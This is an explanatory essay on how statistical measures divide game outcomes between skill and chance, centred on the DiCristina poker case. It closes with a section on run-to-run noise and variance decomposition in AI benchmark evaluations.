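The percentage also depends on who is playing. When Heeb compared the top 10% of players with the bottom 30% in the $5/$10 game, the better player was ahead 88% of the time after 240 hands. By the formula, that is a skill share of 76%, compared with 52% for the two halves of the players in the $1/$2 game. The stakes differed, but the rules and the number of hands were the same.

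Heeb's figures also make it possible to estimate the skill share for any number of hands, a step that neither he nor the court took. Suppose the better player has the same average advantage in every hand, and the hands are independent. After *n* hands the expected lead is *n* times the advantage, while the standard deviation of the lead grows only with √*n*. The lead measured in standard deviations therefore also grows with √*n*, and the probability of being ahead is approximately

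P(ahead after *n* hands) = Φ(*d*√*n*).

Here *d* is the better player's average advantage per hand divided by the standard deviation of one hand's result. The function Φ gives the probability that a quantity with a normal distribution (a bell curve) is less than a given number of standard deviations above its mean. Heeb's 76% at 240 hands requires *d*√240 to be about 0.706, so *d* is about 0.046. This means the better player's average advantage per hand is less than a twentieth of the standard deviation.

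The table uses the unrounded value of *d*, 0.0456, and Heeb's formula for the skill share.

| Hands | Live playing time | Better player ahead (Heeb) | Better player ahead (fitted) | Skill share (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | – | 52% | 4% |
| 30 | 1 hour | – | 60% | 20% |
| 219 | 7.3 hours | – | 75% | 50% |
| 240 | 8 hours | 76% | 76% | 52% |
| 881 | 29 hours | 90% | 91% | 82% |
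| 1,399 | 47 hours | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| 3,000 | 100 hours | – | 99% | 99% |

A constant advantage reproduces Heeb's other two figures to within about a percentage point, although the fit used only the 240-hand result. The estimate for one hand is rough because the normal approximation works well only for a sum of many hands. Most single hands end in a small win or loss, and a few end in a very large one. The true figure could differ noticeably from 4%, but it would have to be more than ten times as large for skill to predominate.

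The crossing point near 219 hands is also imprecise. Fitting the curve to Heeb's 90% at 881 hands instead gives a *d* of about 0.043 and moves the crossing point to about 244 hands, slightly more than are played in an eight-hour session. Heeb's claim that skill predominates within one session is therefore very sensitive to small errors, although his claim about a long tournament is not.

### One hand or a whole evening

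DeRosa thought the court should judge a single hand because a poker player can leave after any hand, while a golfer has to play all 18 holes and a tennis player has to finish the match. He also compared poker to roulette, where twenty reds in a row don't make black more likely on the next spin. The cards in a later hand of poker are likewise as random as those in the first.

The prosecutor made a similar point by asking Heeb about a strong player with two aces, the best starting hand, and a weak player with a seven and a two, probably the worst. The weak player bets $500 and the strong player calls. Heeb agreed that the weak player would still win about one time in eight and could then go home, leaving the strong player no chance to win the money back through skill.

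Heeb answered with an analogy to baseball. A single pitch takes skill from both the pitcher and the batter, but nobody could prove it from one pitch, because a weak pitcher sometimes throws a good ball. Observers need many pitches to detect the skill. Heeb concluded that poker is a game of skill on every hand, even though proving it takes a large number of hands.

This argument conflates two uses of a large number of hands. More data make it easier to establish that skill has some effect. With records of enough single hands, Heeb could show almost beyond doubt that better players have an advantage in one hand, but the advantage would still be small, and the skill share of one hand would stay at about 4%. A longer contest increases the share itself, because the better player's advantage accumulates faster than the random swings. Heeb's formula gives very different skill shares for one hand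 and for a 3,000-hand championship, so poker has no single skill percentage.

Heeb also argued that the right number of hands for the test depends on the game, and proposed 240 for a social session, 300 for a day of a tournament, 900 for a typical World Series of Poker event and 3,000 for its championship. According to Discover's *Are the Best Gamblers Skilled, or Just Lucky?*, he accepted that poker should count as a game of chance if skill took more hands to outweigh luck than most people ever play.

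That standard is sensible because it ties the length of the test to what customers do, but it makes the answer depend on how much they play. Weinstein found that players at DiCristina's club would reach 240 hands in a single session, and some games there lasted eight hours. But the regular customer whose testimony he cited usually played for four or five hours, twice a week. At 30 hands an hour, that is 120 to 150 hands an evening, for which the fitted curve gives a skill share of about 38% to 42%. Over two evenings, or 240 to 300 hands, the share rises to 52% to 57%. By this measure, skill predominated over the customer's typical week but not in a typical evening.

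### Weinstein's fifty percent line

Weinstein first had to decide whether the balance of skill and chance mattered. The Act states that gambling "includes but is not limited to" nine activities, among them bookmaking, slot machines and lotteries. He found it unclear whether the definition covered every game that a state bans or only games resembling those on the list. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in favour of the defendant. He therefore limited the Act to games in which chance predominates, and required the government to show that poker was more likely than not to be one of them.

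Weinstein took "predominate" to mean that skill must account for "more than fifty percent" of the outcome. Heeb's calculations put skill above this threshold, and DeRosa offered no competing estimate. Weinstein accepted Heeb's evidence and acquitted DiCristina, adding that he would have done the same if the expert evidence had been evenly balanced.

Weinstein observed that an amateur golfer may beat an expert on one hole, and that the same can happen in one hand of bridge, though both are games of skill. He judged poker over the number of hands that people would expect to play at a local club. He added that even if a single hand was the right unit of play, Heeb had shown that experts outplay amateurs when they hold the same starting cards. This shows that skill matters within a hand, but it doesn't meet Weinstein's own fifty percent standard, and Heeb had conceded that the cards matter more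 in a single hand.

Dondero welcomed the idea that poker could be a game of skill even in one hand. Dondero would make the single hand the unit for a cash game because it is the smallest unit in which a player pays, faces chance and can win a prize. Like Kinnaird, Dondero objects that no rule sets the length of a longer series. On this view, results over many hands can be evidence of skill but should not settle the case. A single hand is a tidier choice than Weinstein's, but if the court then has to compare percentages, Heeb's figures strongly suggest that chance dominates.

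Dondero would avoid that comparison, and illustrates the problem with a coin-tossing game in which a flick of the wrist raises the probability of the chosen side from 50% to 98%. Dondero argues that a strict fifty percent rule would still make this a game of chance, because chance alone accounts for half of the result. That follows only if the court counts as luck every win that an unskilled player would also have had. Heeb's formula gives a skill share of 96% for the same game, so two people can agree on every probability and on the fifty percent line and still classify the game differently.

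Dondero also complains that Weinstein blurred an old legal distinction between chance and accident. A gust of wind that spoils a golf shot is an accident because it interferes with what the golfer was trying to do. Weinstein compared lucky bounces in golf with lucky cards, but under this distinction only the cards count as chance, because the shuffle is part of how poker produces a result. A statistician looking at the results would treat both the bounces and the cards as random variation.

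Weinstein distinguished poker from sports betting because a poker player can influence the game, for instance by bluffing, while a sports bettor can't. Karmeier later used much the same reasoning against fantasy contests. The government replied that every such decision in poker is a reaction to randomly dealt cards. That is true, but reacting well to random events is a large part of what people mean by skill at cards.

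His ruling left the club illegal under state law, because he accepted that poker is gambling under the "material degree" rule in New York's criminal code. Evidence from the same hands could therefore support a conviction under state law and an acquittal under federal law.

### The reversal on appeal

On 6 August 2013, less than a year after the acquittal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ordered the trial court to reinstate the jury's verdict in *United States v. DiCristina* (2013). It held that the Act has only three requirements. The business must break state law, it must involve at least five people who run or own it, and it must operate for more than 30 days or take in more than $2,000 in a single day. DiCristina's club met all three, and he no longer disputed that poker was gambling under New York law.

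The appeals court read the list of nine activities as examples, because Congress introduced it with "includes but is not limited to" and used "means" to define other terms in the same section. The judges saw no ambiguity, so they did not apply the rule of lenity. They called the question of whether skill or chance predominates in poker "inapposite".

The legislative history supported this reading. In the 1970 debate, Congressman Mikva worried that the bill would turn a friendly poker game that ran past midnight into a federal crime. Congressman Poff replied that such a game would not meet the bill's requirement of a business of a certain size, without claiming that poker is a game of skill.

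The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit mentioned the difficulty of Weinstein's approach only in a footnote, where it noted that asking whether skill predominates in each game would make the statute complex and unpredictable to apply, as Weinstein had acknowledged. It did not examine Heeb's data, his formula or the choice of 240 hands.

DiCristina asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Verrilli, Raman and Meisler opposed the request on the government's behalf in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. They reduced the expert evidence to the claim that a more skilful player would probably do better over hundreds of hands. They defended the conviction on the wording of the Act and did not argue that chance predominates in poker. On 24 February 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the conviction in place (SCOTUSblog, *DiCristina v. United States*). No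 higher court had ruled on whether Heeb's statistics were right.

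## Why statistical measures disagree about how much of a game is skill

Judge Weinstein acquitted Lawrence DiCristina because the evidence put skill at more than fifty percent of the outcome in poker. This standard leaves open a question that Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) ask in *Measuring skill and chance in games*: "50 percent of what?" Heeb used a rescaled winning percentage. Other researchers have used the variation in players' results, the spread of their ratings, the value of knowing the cards in advance, or the rate at which people improve. Some conclude that poker is mostly skill and others that it is mostly chance. Their data differed, but different measures can also lead to opposite conclusions when applied to the same records.

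### Skill as a share of the variation

One approach separates lasting differences between players from the luck of each play. Write a player's result in one play as

*x* = *m* + *a* + *e*.

Here *m* is the average result of all players, *a* is how far this player's long-run average lies above or below *m*, and *e* is the luck of that play. Let *B* be the variance of *a* between players and *W* the variance of *e* within one player's results. Assume the luck in each play is independent of ability and of the luck in every other play.

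Now average each player's results over *n* plays. Ability stays the same from play to play, so the variance between players remains *B*. Luck partly cancels out, as it does over many coin tosses, and its variance falls to *W*/*n*. The players' averages therefore have a total variance of *B* + *W*/*n*, and skill accounts for this fraction of it:

skill share = *B* / (*B* + *W*/*n*).

The two parts are equal when *n* = *W*/*B*. Skill dominates over any larger number of plays and luck over any smaller number.

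The skill share also measures how well results persist. If the same people complete two separate sets of *n* plays, the covariance between their averages in the two sets is *B*, and the averages in each set have variance *B* + *W*/*n*. The correlation between the two sets of averages is therefore *B*/(*B* + *W*/*n*), which is the skill share. For a single play, this is the intraclass correlation, which researchers also use for AI agents.

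Suppose that in an invented card game, the luck of one round has a standard deviation of 10 points, so *W* is 100. The long-run averages of players at a local club have a standard deviation of 1 point per round, so *B* is 1. Skill then accounts for 1/101, or about 1%, of the variation in a single round, and 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, over 100 rounds. The standard deviation of long-run averages is 0.5 points among professionals, who are more alike, and 2 points in an open tournament, which attracts both beginners and experts.

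| Rounds | Professionals (*B* = 0.25) | Club members (*B* = 1) | Open tournament (*B* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |
| 25 | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 100 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 400 | 50% | 80% | 94% |

The rules and the luck of the cards are the same throughout the table. An expert witness could truthfully give any of these percentages, but a court could not use one without knowing how many rounds and which players it refers to.

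The number of plays can even change how games rank against each other. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, estimated the role of luck in a single game in each of four North American professional sports and found the least luck in American football. In *The Success Equation* (2012), Mauboussin compared whole seasons by dividing the variance in teams' winning percentages that luck alone would produce by the observed variance. Football ranked high in luck on this measure because its teams played only 16 games a season, while baseball teams played 162.

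### Four questions that detect skill

Levitt, Miles and Rosenfield thought that courts were wrong to ask whether chance swamps skill in a single hand of poker. They call that view "unduly narrow" in the abstract that appears in Turtle Talk's *Is Texas Hold ‘Em a Game of Chance?*. They proposed four questions instead, which Getty, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Luck and the Law*, set out as follows:

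1. Do players have different expected payoffs?
2. Can an observer predict who will do better from facts known before play?
3. Do a player's actions affect the payoff?
4. Do the same players keep doing well over time?

If the answer to all four questions is no, the game is one of chance. Levitt, Miles and Rosenfield applied their tests to thousands of online hands and found with each test that skill has an important influence.

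*The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker* (Levitt and Miles, 2011) provides an example of the second question. It found that players already known as highly skilled made an average return of over 30% on their entry fees in the 2010 World Series of Poker, while everyone else lost 15%. Because the skilled group was fixed in advance, the result avoids DeRosa's objection about picking winners after the fact.

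A yes to these questions shows that *B* is greater than zero, but it doesn't show how *B* compares with *W*.

A short trial also doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant. Preposterous Universe's *Poker Is a Game of Skill* quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 300 people played 60 hands each, with three experts and three average players at every table. The experimenters controlled the deal so that one player of each kind received good cards, one average cards and one bad cards. The experts did not finish with more money than the average players. This is some evidence that expertise matters little over 60 hands, but it doesn't show whether expertise matters over 1,000.

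### First-half and second-half results on FanDuel

Getty and colleagues examined the first, third and fourth questions using data from two seasons of FanDuel fantasy contests in baseball, basketball, American football and ice hockey. FanDuel supplied the data and part of the funding. The researchers state that it had no editorial control, but it had a commercial interest in the results.

They first dropped every player's last five games because people tend to quit after a run of losses, a bias DeRosa had also raised. The least active players still won only 48% of the time on average, compared with 61% for the most active. Real line-ups also beat randomly generated ones, from 62% of the time in hockey to 95% in basketball, though these figures depend partly on how the researchers generated the random line-ups.

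To measure persistence, they compared the share of contests that each player won in the first half of the season, *p*, with the share in the second half, *q*. They then calculated

*S* = (*p* + *q* − 1)/√2 and *T* = (*q* − *p*)/√2.

*S* captures how far a player was above or below a 50% record over the whole season, and *T* captures how much the record changed between halves. Their metric is

*R*\* = 1 − (variance of *T*) / (variance of *S*),

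with more weight on players whose winning percentages are more precise. In a game of pure chance, players' records vary as much between halves as they do around 50%, so *R*\* is about zero. If skill alone decides the results, *q* equals *p* for everyone and *R*\* is one.

This is the variance share in another form. If each player has *n* contests, half in each part of the season, the variance of *T* is 2*W*/*n* and the variance of *S* is 2*B* + 2*W*/*n*. Substituting these into the formula gives *B*/(*B* + *W*/*n*).

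*R*\* passed one half when the researchers limited the sample to people with at least about 5 games in basketball, 20 in baseball, 25 in football and 40 in hockey. Many people in the sample had played far more than the minimum, so the number of games needed for skill to outweigh luck is higher than these figures. Even if it were only 5 in basketball, skill would account for just a sixth of the variation in a single game.

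Getty and colleagues used a second method, which led them to suggest that skill always dominates in fantasy basketball, however few games people play. The Illinois Supreme Court relied on a finding of this kind in *Dew-Becker v. Wu*. The method starts with even odds between two extreme descriptions of the game, one in which every entry is a coin toss and one in which the better player always wins, and updates those odds with players' records. A game that is 20% skill fits neither description, so records that favor the second over the first don't show that skill accounts for more than half of the game.

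A worse problem is that the method treats entries as independent, which Getty and colleagues acknowledge they typically are not. A FanDuel player can enter the same line-up many times. Suppose someone enters 100 copies in a contest where the top half wins. All 100 get the same score, so they win or lose together. If they win, the coin-toss description assigns that result a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰, while the skill description assigns it about one in 100. The calculation therefore treats a single lucky line-up as overwhelming evidence of skill. *R*\* is the more trustworthy of their two methods.

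### Replacing half of chess with coin tosses

Duersch and colleagues wanted a fifty percent line that would work for any game. They started with Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use to rank players. If player *i* has rating *R*ᵢ and player *j* has rating *R*ⱼ, the expected score of player *i* is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.64. After each match, a player's rating changes by *k* times the difference between the actual and expected scores. For each game, the researchers chose the value of *k* that best predicted the match results, and they used the standard deviation of the ratings as their measure of skill. In a game of pure chance, past results don't help to predict the next match, so the ratings stay close together.

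The benchmark, called 50%-chess, is a set of 4.25 million chess games with a random half of the results replaced by coin tosses, adjusted to produce as many draws as real chess. By this measure, a game is predominantly skill if its players' ratings are more spread out than those in 50%-chess.

Among players with at least 25 matches, chess had a spread of 172 points and 50%-chess had 45. An online version of Tetris had 96, well above 50%-chess. Backgammon had 25, and poker had between 18 and 23 depending on the number of players. The researchers had to replace about three-quarters of chess results with coin tosses to bring its spread down to poker's.

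In the two-player version of poker, someone whose rating was one standard deviation above the opponent's won about 53% of the time. That player would need 105 matches to have a 75% chance of winning more than half of them. Both figures change considerably with the choice of players:

| Players included | Spread in two-player poker | Spread in 50%-chess | Poker matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6 | 29 | 1,471 |
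| At least 25 matches | 23 | 45 | 105 |
| At least 100 matches | 31 | 57 | 59 |

Newcomers reduce the spread of ratings because everyone starts at zero and a few matches barely change a rating. Poker stays below 50%-chess in every row, so that ordering is robust, even though the number of matches needed varies 25-fold.

The benchmark is more debatable. Ratings in 50%-chess have only about a quarter of the spread of those in real chess, so "50%" describes how the researchers mixed the results, not half of any measured amount of skill. The comparison also depends on what counts as one match. The researchers used a whole tournament with a $3.50 entry fee for poker and a single game for chess. If they had treated ten poker tournaments as one match, the better player would have won more often and the ratings would have spread out more.

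German courts treat the card game skat as a game of skill in tournaments of at least 36 rounds. But the online matches in the data had between 3 and 12 rounds, and skat fell below the line with a spread of 29. Two-player online Yahtzee fell further below, with a spread of 21, although the website gave both opponents the same dice rolls. A narrow spread therefore doesn't prove that the dice favoured one side.

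Duersch and colleagues classify poker as mostly chance, yet some people make a living from it. The researchers explain that professionals play a very large number of matches, often several at once, so a small advantage adds up. Professionals also look for weak opponents. In two-player poker, the average rating gap between opponents was 1.32 standard deviations, twice the figure for chess, where organisers and players tend to prefer even matches.

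### A player who knows the cards

Borm and van der Genugten (2001) proposed a measure that doesn't depend on how widely real players differ. They compare the expected winnings of a beginner, an expert and an imaginary player who knows exactly which cards will come. The gap between the beginner and the expert represents what a person can learn. The gap between the expert and the informed player represents what nobody can learn, because it depends on foreseeing chance. The skill share is

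(expert − beginner) / (informed player − beginner).

If the beginner loses 2 points per hand, the expert wins 1 and the informed player wins 10, the skill share is 3/12, or 25%. Over 1,000 hands, all three totals are 1,000 times as large, so the skill share is still 25%, but on the variance measure the same game could go from almost all luck to almost all skill.

This measure would suit a court that wants one number for the rules of a game, although the court would still have to decide how badly a beginner plays. In practice, the expected winnings are hard to calculate. Researchers have calculated them for simplified forms of poker and found a substantial degree of skill. Potter van Loon and colleagues explain that nobody can calculate them accurately for no-limit Texas Hold'em, because the possible situations are virtually endless and the best play depends on what the players believe about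 each other.

Guo, Khuu and colleagues (2019), in *Distinguishing Luck from Skill through Statistical Simulation*, separate luck from skill within each hand instead. They estimate each player's expected profit at every stage. A change from new cards counts as luck, and a change from a bet or a fold counts as skill. They tested these definitions on computer strategies and consider them valid. But in one of their pairings, luck and skill had a correlation of 0.94, so the method had hardly separated them. The method also counts any bet that makes the opponent fold as a gain from skill, even a reckless one.

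### From 240 hands to 1,500

Potter van Loon and colleagues estimated how long people must play before skill dominates in ordinary online poker. They used 456 million results, one for each player in each hand, from a year of games at three levels of stakes. They concluded that skill dominates after about 1,500 hands. Duersch and colleagues describe this as the point at which a player ranked in the top 1% has more than a 75% chance of being ahead of one in the bottom 1%. Fiedler and Rock had earlier estimated about 750 hands.

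Heeb needed only 240 hands to get the better player above 75%, even though he compared the upper and lower halves of the players. Comparing the very best with the very worst should take fewer hands, because they should be easier to tell apart. The comparison group therefore can't explain this gap, and differences in the data or the methods of ranking players must have contributed.

Heeb's own standard depends on how many hands most people play. In the data of Potter van Loon and colleagues, 59% of players played fewer than 100 hands, though many of them probably also played at other stakes. The most active 1% accounted for more than half of all hands and averaged over 40,000 each. By the same 1,500-hand rule, poker was therefore a game of chance for most players, although those for whom it was a game of skill played most of the hands.

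The evidence that players' results persist also depends on whether each player or each hand counts equally. The researchers ranked players by their winnings over six months and followed them for the next six. Before the house's cut, the former top tenth lost an average of 23 big blinds per 100 hands in the second period if every player counts equally, but won 5 if every hand does. (The big blind is the larger of the compulsory opening bets.) The former bottom tenth did worse by both measures, losing 43 when weighted by player and 6 when weighted by hand.

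### Two verdicts on the same poker game

Statistical measures of skill disagree even when everyone accepts the same winning percentage. If the stronger of two players wins 75% of their matches, the game is 50% skill by Heeb's formula.

The variance measure gives a different answer, 25%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the stronger player averages 0.75 and the weaker one 0.25. Each is 0.25 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between them is 0.25², or 0.0625. The total variance of a single result is 0.25, as it is for a fair coin, and skill's share is 0.0625/0.25. For any winning percentage, the variance share in such a contest is the square of Heeb's figure, so it reaches 50% only when the stronger player wins about 85% of the time.

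Gilbert and Wells offer another definition, based on how much knowing who is playing reduces an observer's uncertainty about the result. It gives a skill share of 19% for this contest. They also use a variance measure, and for a single game in the 2015 American football season, their two methods give skill shares of 9% and 35%.

These choices could decide a case like DiCristina's. On the curve fitted to Heeb's poker results, a 300-hand day of tournament play is 57% skill by his formula and 33% by the variance measure. Skill reaches 50% after about 219 hands by the first measure and about 530 by the second. Both calculations are arithmetically correct and use the same players, cards and winning percentages.

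Bewersdorff's *Games of Chance vs. Games of Skill* gives a reason to prefer the 75% line in a fair two-player game without draws. As in Heeb's formula, if the better player wins more than 75% of matches, chance cannot have decided more than half of them. This is close to what a court means when it asks what determines the result. But a lower winning percentage doesn't prove that chance predominates, because two skilful players may be close in ability.

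### Scoring how much players learn

Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues (2024), in *Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking*, define skill mainly as improvement with practice. They studied chess, rummy, ludo (a dice-based race game) and teen patti (a three-card betting game). The chess data came from the website Lichess, and the rest came from the company Games24x7. For each game, they used regression to predict players' win rates in a second period from their win rates in the first and their experience in both. For chess, they used ratings as a proxy for experience.

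They converted each predictor's *t*-statistic (its estimated effect divided by its standard error) to a number between 0 and 1. The score weights earlier experience by four-sevenths, earlier win rate by two-sevenths and current experience by one-seventh. They gave learning the most weight because a high early win rate might reflect luck or practice before the data began, and because they think courts are more likely to recognise skill that comes from effort. Chess scored 1.00, ludo 0.64, rummy 0.62 and teen patti 0.43. The order of ludo and rummy changed when they varied the weights and cut-offs.

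Teen patti came last largely because of how the parts of the score were weighted. Its players' earlier win rates very strongly predicted their later ones, which would count as clear evidence of skill in a test of persistence. But players with more earlier experience did slightly worse, so the game got zero for the most heavily weighted part of the score.

A more serious weakness is that *t*-statistics measure the strength of the evidence, so they grow with the amount of data. With four times as many rummy players and the same effects, the *t*-statistics would double and rummy's score would rise from 0.62 to about 0.86. A small sample lowers the score. Banerjee and colleagues also analysed classical chess, using ten players who had entered the same elite tournaments in two successive years, and found no significant predictor. They did not score this group, but their formula would give it about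 0.23, well below teen patti.

### When everyone is equally good

The sample of ten is one reason for that result, but elite chess players are also much closer in ability than the general public. On most of these measures, the skill share falls as players become closer in ability, however skilful they are. In the variance formula, *B* shrinks while *W* stays the same. Duersch and colleagues point out that if all chess players were equally good, their own method would classify chess as a game of chance.

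Gilbert and Wells analysed about 65,000 games between leading chess players and estimated that luck accounted for 64% of the variation in performance in a single game. They count every temporary fluctuation as luck, including a strong player's failure to notice a good move. By that standard, one game of top-level chess is mostly luck, although Duersch and colleagues use chess as their model of skill. Mauboussin uses the term "paradox of skill" for this tendency of luck to matter more when players are closely matched in skill.

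Matchmaking has a similar effect. If good and weak players each play only within their own group, everyone wins about half the time, so winning percentages are a poor measure of skill. Elo ratings can correct for this, but only if the two groups sometimes play each other.

Bewersdorff describes two games that show how skill can fail to affect results. Each starts with a random draw that settles the winner half the time. Otherwise, the players in the first game draw colours and play a chess ending in which White has a king and rook against a lone king. Any competent player wins this ending with White, so each player wins half of all games. In the second game they play Go instead, and the more experienced player wins 75% overall. The two games have the same amount of built-in chance. The chess ending still takes skill, since a complete beginner would struggle to win it, but it doesn't separate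 these players.

A court can avoid this problem by choosing a different opponent. According to Bewersdorff, Germany's Imperial Court of Justice in 1928 compared an average player who used skill with one who acted at random. Chess easily passes such a test, even if its usual players are equally matched, because someone who moves at random will almost always lose. But customers seldom face opponents who play at random, so a game could also pass when its usual players have little influence over which of them wins.

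## How much AI scores change from run to run

An AI evaluator can give a model the same item 64 times and count the successes, because a language model starts each run afresh unless someone gives it a record of the last one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that this is unusual, since people can't fully forget what they were thinking and doctors can't undo a treatment to try it again on the same patient. A poker player can't play the same hand twice with no memory of the first time either, so Heeb had to infer the luck in poker from many different hands.

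### Why identical runs differ

Most of the variation starts with the random choice of tokens. In an agent, a small difference in wording can lead to a different command, which returns different information and affects every later step. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs to see where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, the median first difference was at the fifth token at its usual temperature of 1.0, and at the 56th at temperature 0.

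One of their examples is a change to the part of Django, a web software package, that splits long lists into pages. The model Qwen3-32B attempted it twice at temperature 0, and the two runs matched for the first 93 tokens. In one run, the model then planned to search for the relevant code, looked inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other, it planned to check the source code more generally, searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the item.

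Once a rounding difference has separated two runs like this, nothing makes them converge again. By the end they may differ as much as two runs with randomly drawn tokens. This probably explains why temperature 0 didn't make the scores steadier. For all six agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the run-to-run standard deviation stayed the same or rose. The setting did change the average score they were trying to measure, however. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with one of the two programs that connected it to the computer.

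Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, compared strategies for getting a model to reason, such as voting among several answers or searching through partial solutions. They also found that setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread in scores. Clearer prompts and better software for reading the answers raised average scores but left the spread unchanged. More reasoning effort raised the cost without making scores reliably better or steadier. The exception was a number puzzle called Game of 24, where replacing the search strategies' rough evaluation of each partial solution with an exact one raised scores and made them vary less.

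The computers and online services that an agent uses also make scores vary. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the most and least generous computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. A constant shortage of memory shifts every run in the same direction, while an intermittent one makes runs differ. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers followed Anthropic's method by running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing a level that does not affect the results. This led to fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Time limits can matter even on question-and-answer tests. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) counted any answer that took more than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow web search could make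 a model fail a question it would otherwise get right.

Graders can vary as well. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this separately on 258 tasks in which an agent takes information from images and acts on it with software tools. They had a language model grade the same recorded attempts three times, and the standard deviation of the score was 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi K2.6. They also ran both agents from the start three times, which gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. Full runs include variation from the grader as well as the agent, so their standard deviations should be larger. Kimi's was smaller, which shows that three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. All four figures are small on a test where models scored between 12% and 49%.

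Rerunning a grader can't reveal an error it makes every time. On a sample of 100 attempts, this grader passed 34, while the majority vote of three human experts passed 44. Rerunning the grader would have produced about the same gap.

### Run noise and the luck of the draw

Rerunning a test also can't show whether its items happened to suit the model. To separate this luck from the noise between runs, let *p* be the model's probability of passing a given item, and let *m* be the average of *p* across items. If the model attempts one randomly drawn item, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, its score is 1 with probability *m* and therefore has variance *m*(1 − *m*).

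For any one item, the variance of repeated attempts is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging this over the items gives

average of *p*(1 − *p*) = *m* − average of *p*².

The success probabilities themselves have the variance

variance of *p* = average of *p*² − *m*².

When the two lines are added, the average of *p*² cancels and leaves *m* − *m*², which is *m*(1 − *m*). Therefore

*m*(1 − *m*) = variance of *p* + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

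Wang calls the first part data noise because it comes from which items are drawn, and the second prediction noise because it comes from different answers to the same item.

Take a test of 500 items, of which a model always solves 250, never solves 150 and solves the other 100 half the time.

| Items | *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | (*p* − 0.6)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
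| 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Average over all 500 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The expected score is 60%. The two parts of the variance, 0.19 and 0.05, add up to 0.24, which is 0.6 × 0.4. If the evaluator reruns the same 500 items, only the second part makes the score vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.05/500), or 1.0 point. The standard error that also accounts for the draw of items is √(0.24/500), or 2.2 points. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between items, is 0.19/0.24, or 0.79.

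The 1.0-point figure is the right one for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on these exact items. Most evaluators want to know generalized accuracy, and for that the right figure is 2.2 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the first figure to 0.3 points but the second only to 2.0, because every run uses the same sample of items.

Treating ten runs of 500 items as 5,000 independent attempts gives a standard error of √(0.24/5,000), or 0.7 points, which is too large for a claim about these 500 items and far too small for a claim about similar items. Mustahsan and colleagues give this formula, although the confidence intervals in their results are much wider and clearly account for which questions were drawn. They also show that an evaluator with a fixed budget should usually use it to test more items. If the variance between items is five times the variance within them, trying 100 items four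 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying 10 items 40 times each.

In the worked example, all the run noise comes from 100 unstable items. Real tests also mix stable and unstable items. According to *AgentLens* (2026), a programming agent built on the model GLM-5.1 passed 15 of 32 test points in all five identical runs, failed one in all five, and varied on the other 16. On the physics software tasks in *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), 82.5% of model-task pairs had the same outcome in all five runs. Some of these items are less stable than they look, because a model with a 90% chance of passing an item will pass it five times in a row 59% of the time.

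The calculation of the 1.0 point assumes that luck is independent from item to item. A slow server could break this assumption by lowering scores across a whole run. Potatmitis and colleagues looked for such shared effects in 30 repeated runs of each system and found that they accounted for only about 1% of the variance in item results. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained after they accounted for the test, the system, the item and the amount of text produced. Even a small shared effect can matter, though, because it doesn't average out across items as independent luck does.

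### What the intraclass correlation measures

The intraclass correlation has the same formula as the skill share for a single play of a game, but with items in place of players. A high value in a game means that some players are consistently better than others, while a high value for one AI agent means that some items are consistently harder than others, so it does not measure how much of the agent's score comes from skill.

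Mustahsan and colleagues calculated it from 64 attempts at each question. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which tests AI assistants at three levels of difficulty, and 50 from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The table shows two models, both with web search. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Average of *p*(1 − *p*) |
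|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level (26) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| GAIA, hardest level (26) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-5 was both more accurate and more consistent than GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions. But the last column shows that GPT-5's answers to the same question had about twice the variance of GPT-4o's. If both models repeated the 26 questions many times, GPT-5's score would have a standard deviation of about 6.0 points and GPT-4o's about 4.1. GPT-4o's intraclass correlation is low because it fails nearly every question, so the differences between questions are small compared with the noise.

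Mustahsan and colleagues advise engineers choosing a component for a larger system to trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises. Their FRAMES results are a good argument against this rule, because GPT-5 leads by 14 points despite having the lower correlation. With 64 attempts at every question, the standard error of that difference from run noise is only about 0.7 points, so lucky runs can't explain the lead on those 50 questions. An engineer may still prefer a component whose failures are predictable, but that is a separate issue from whether the improvement is real.

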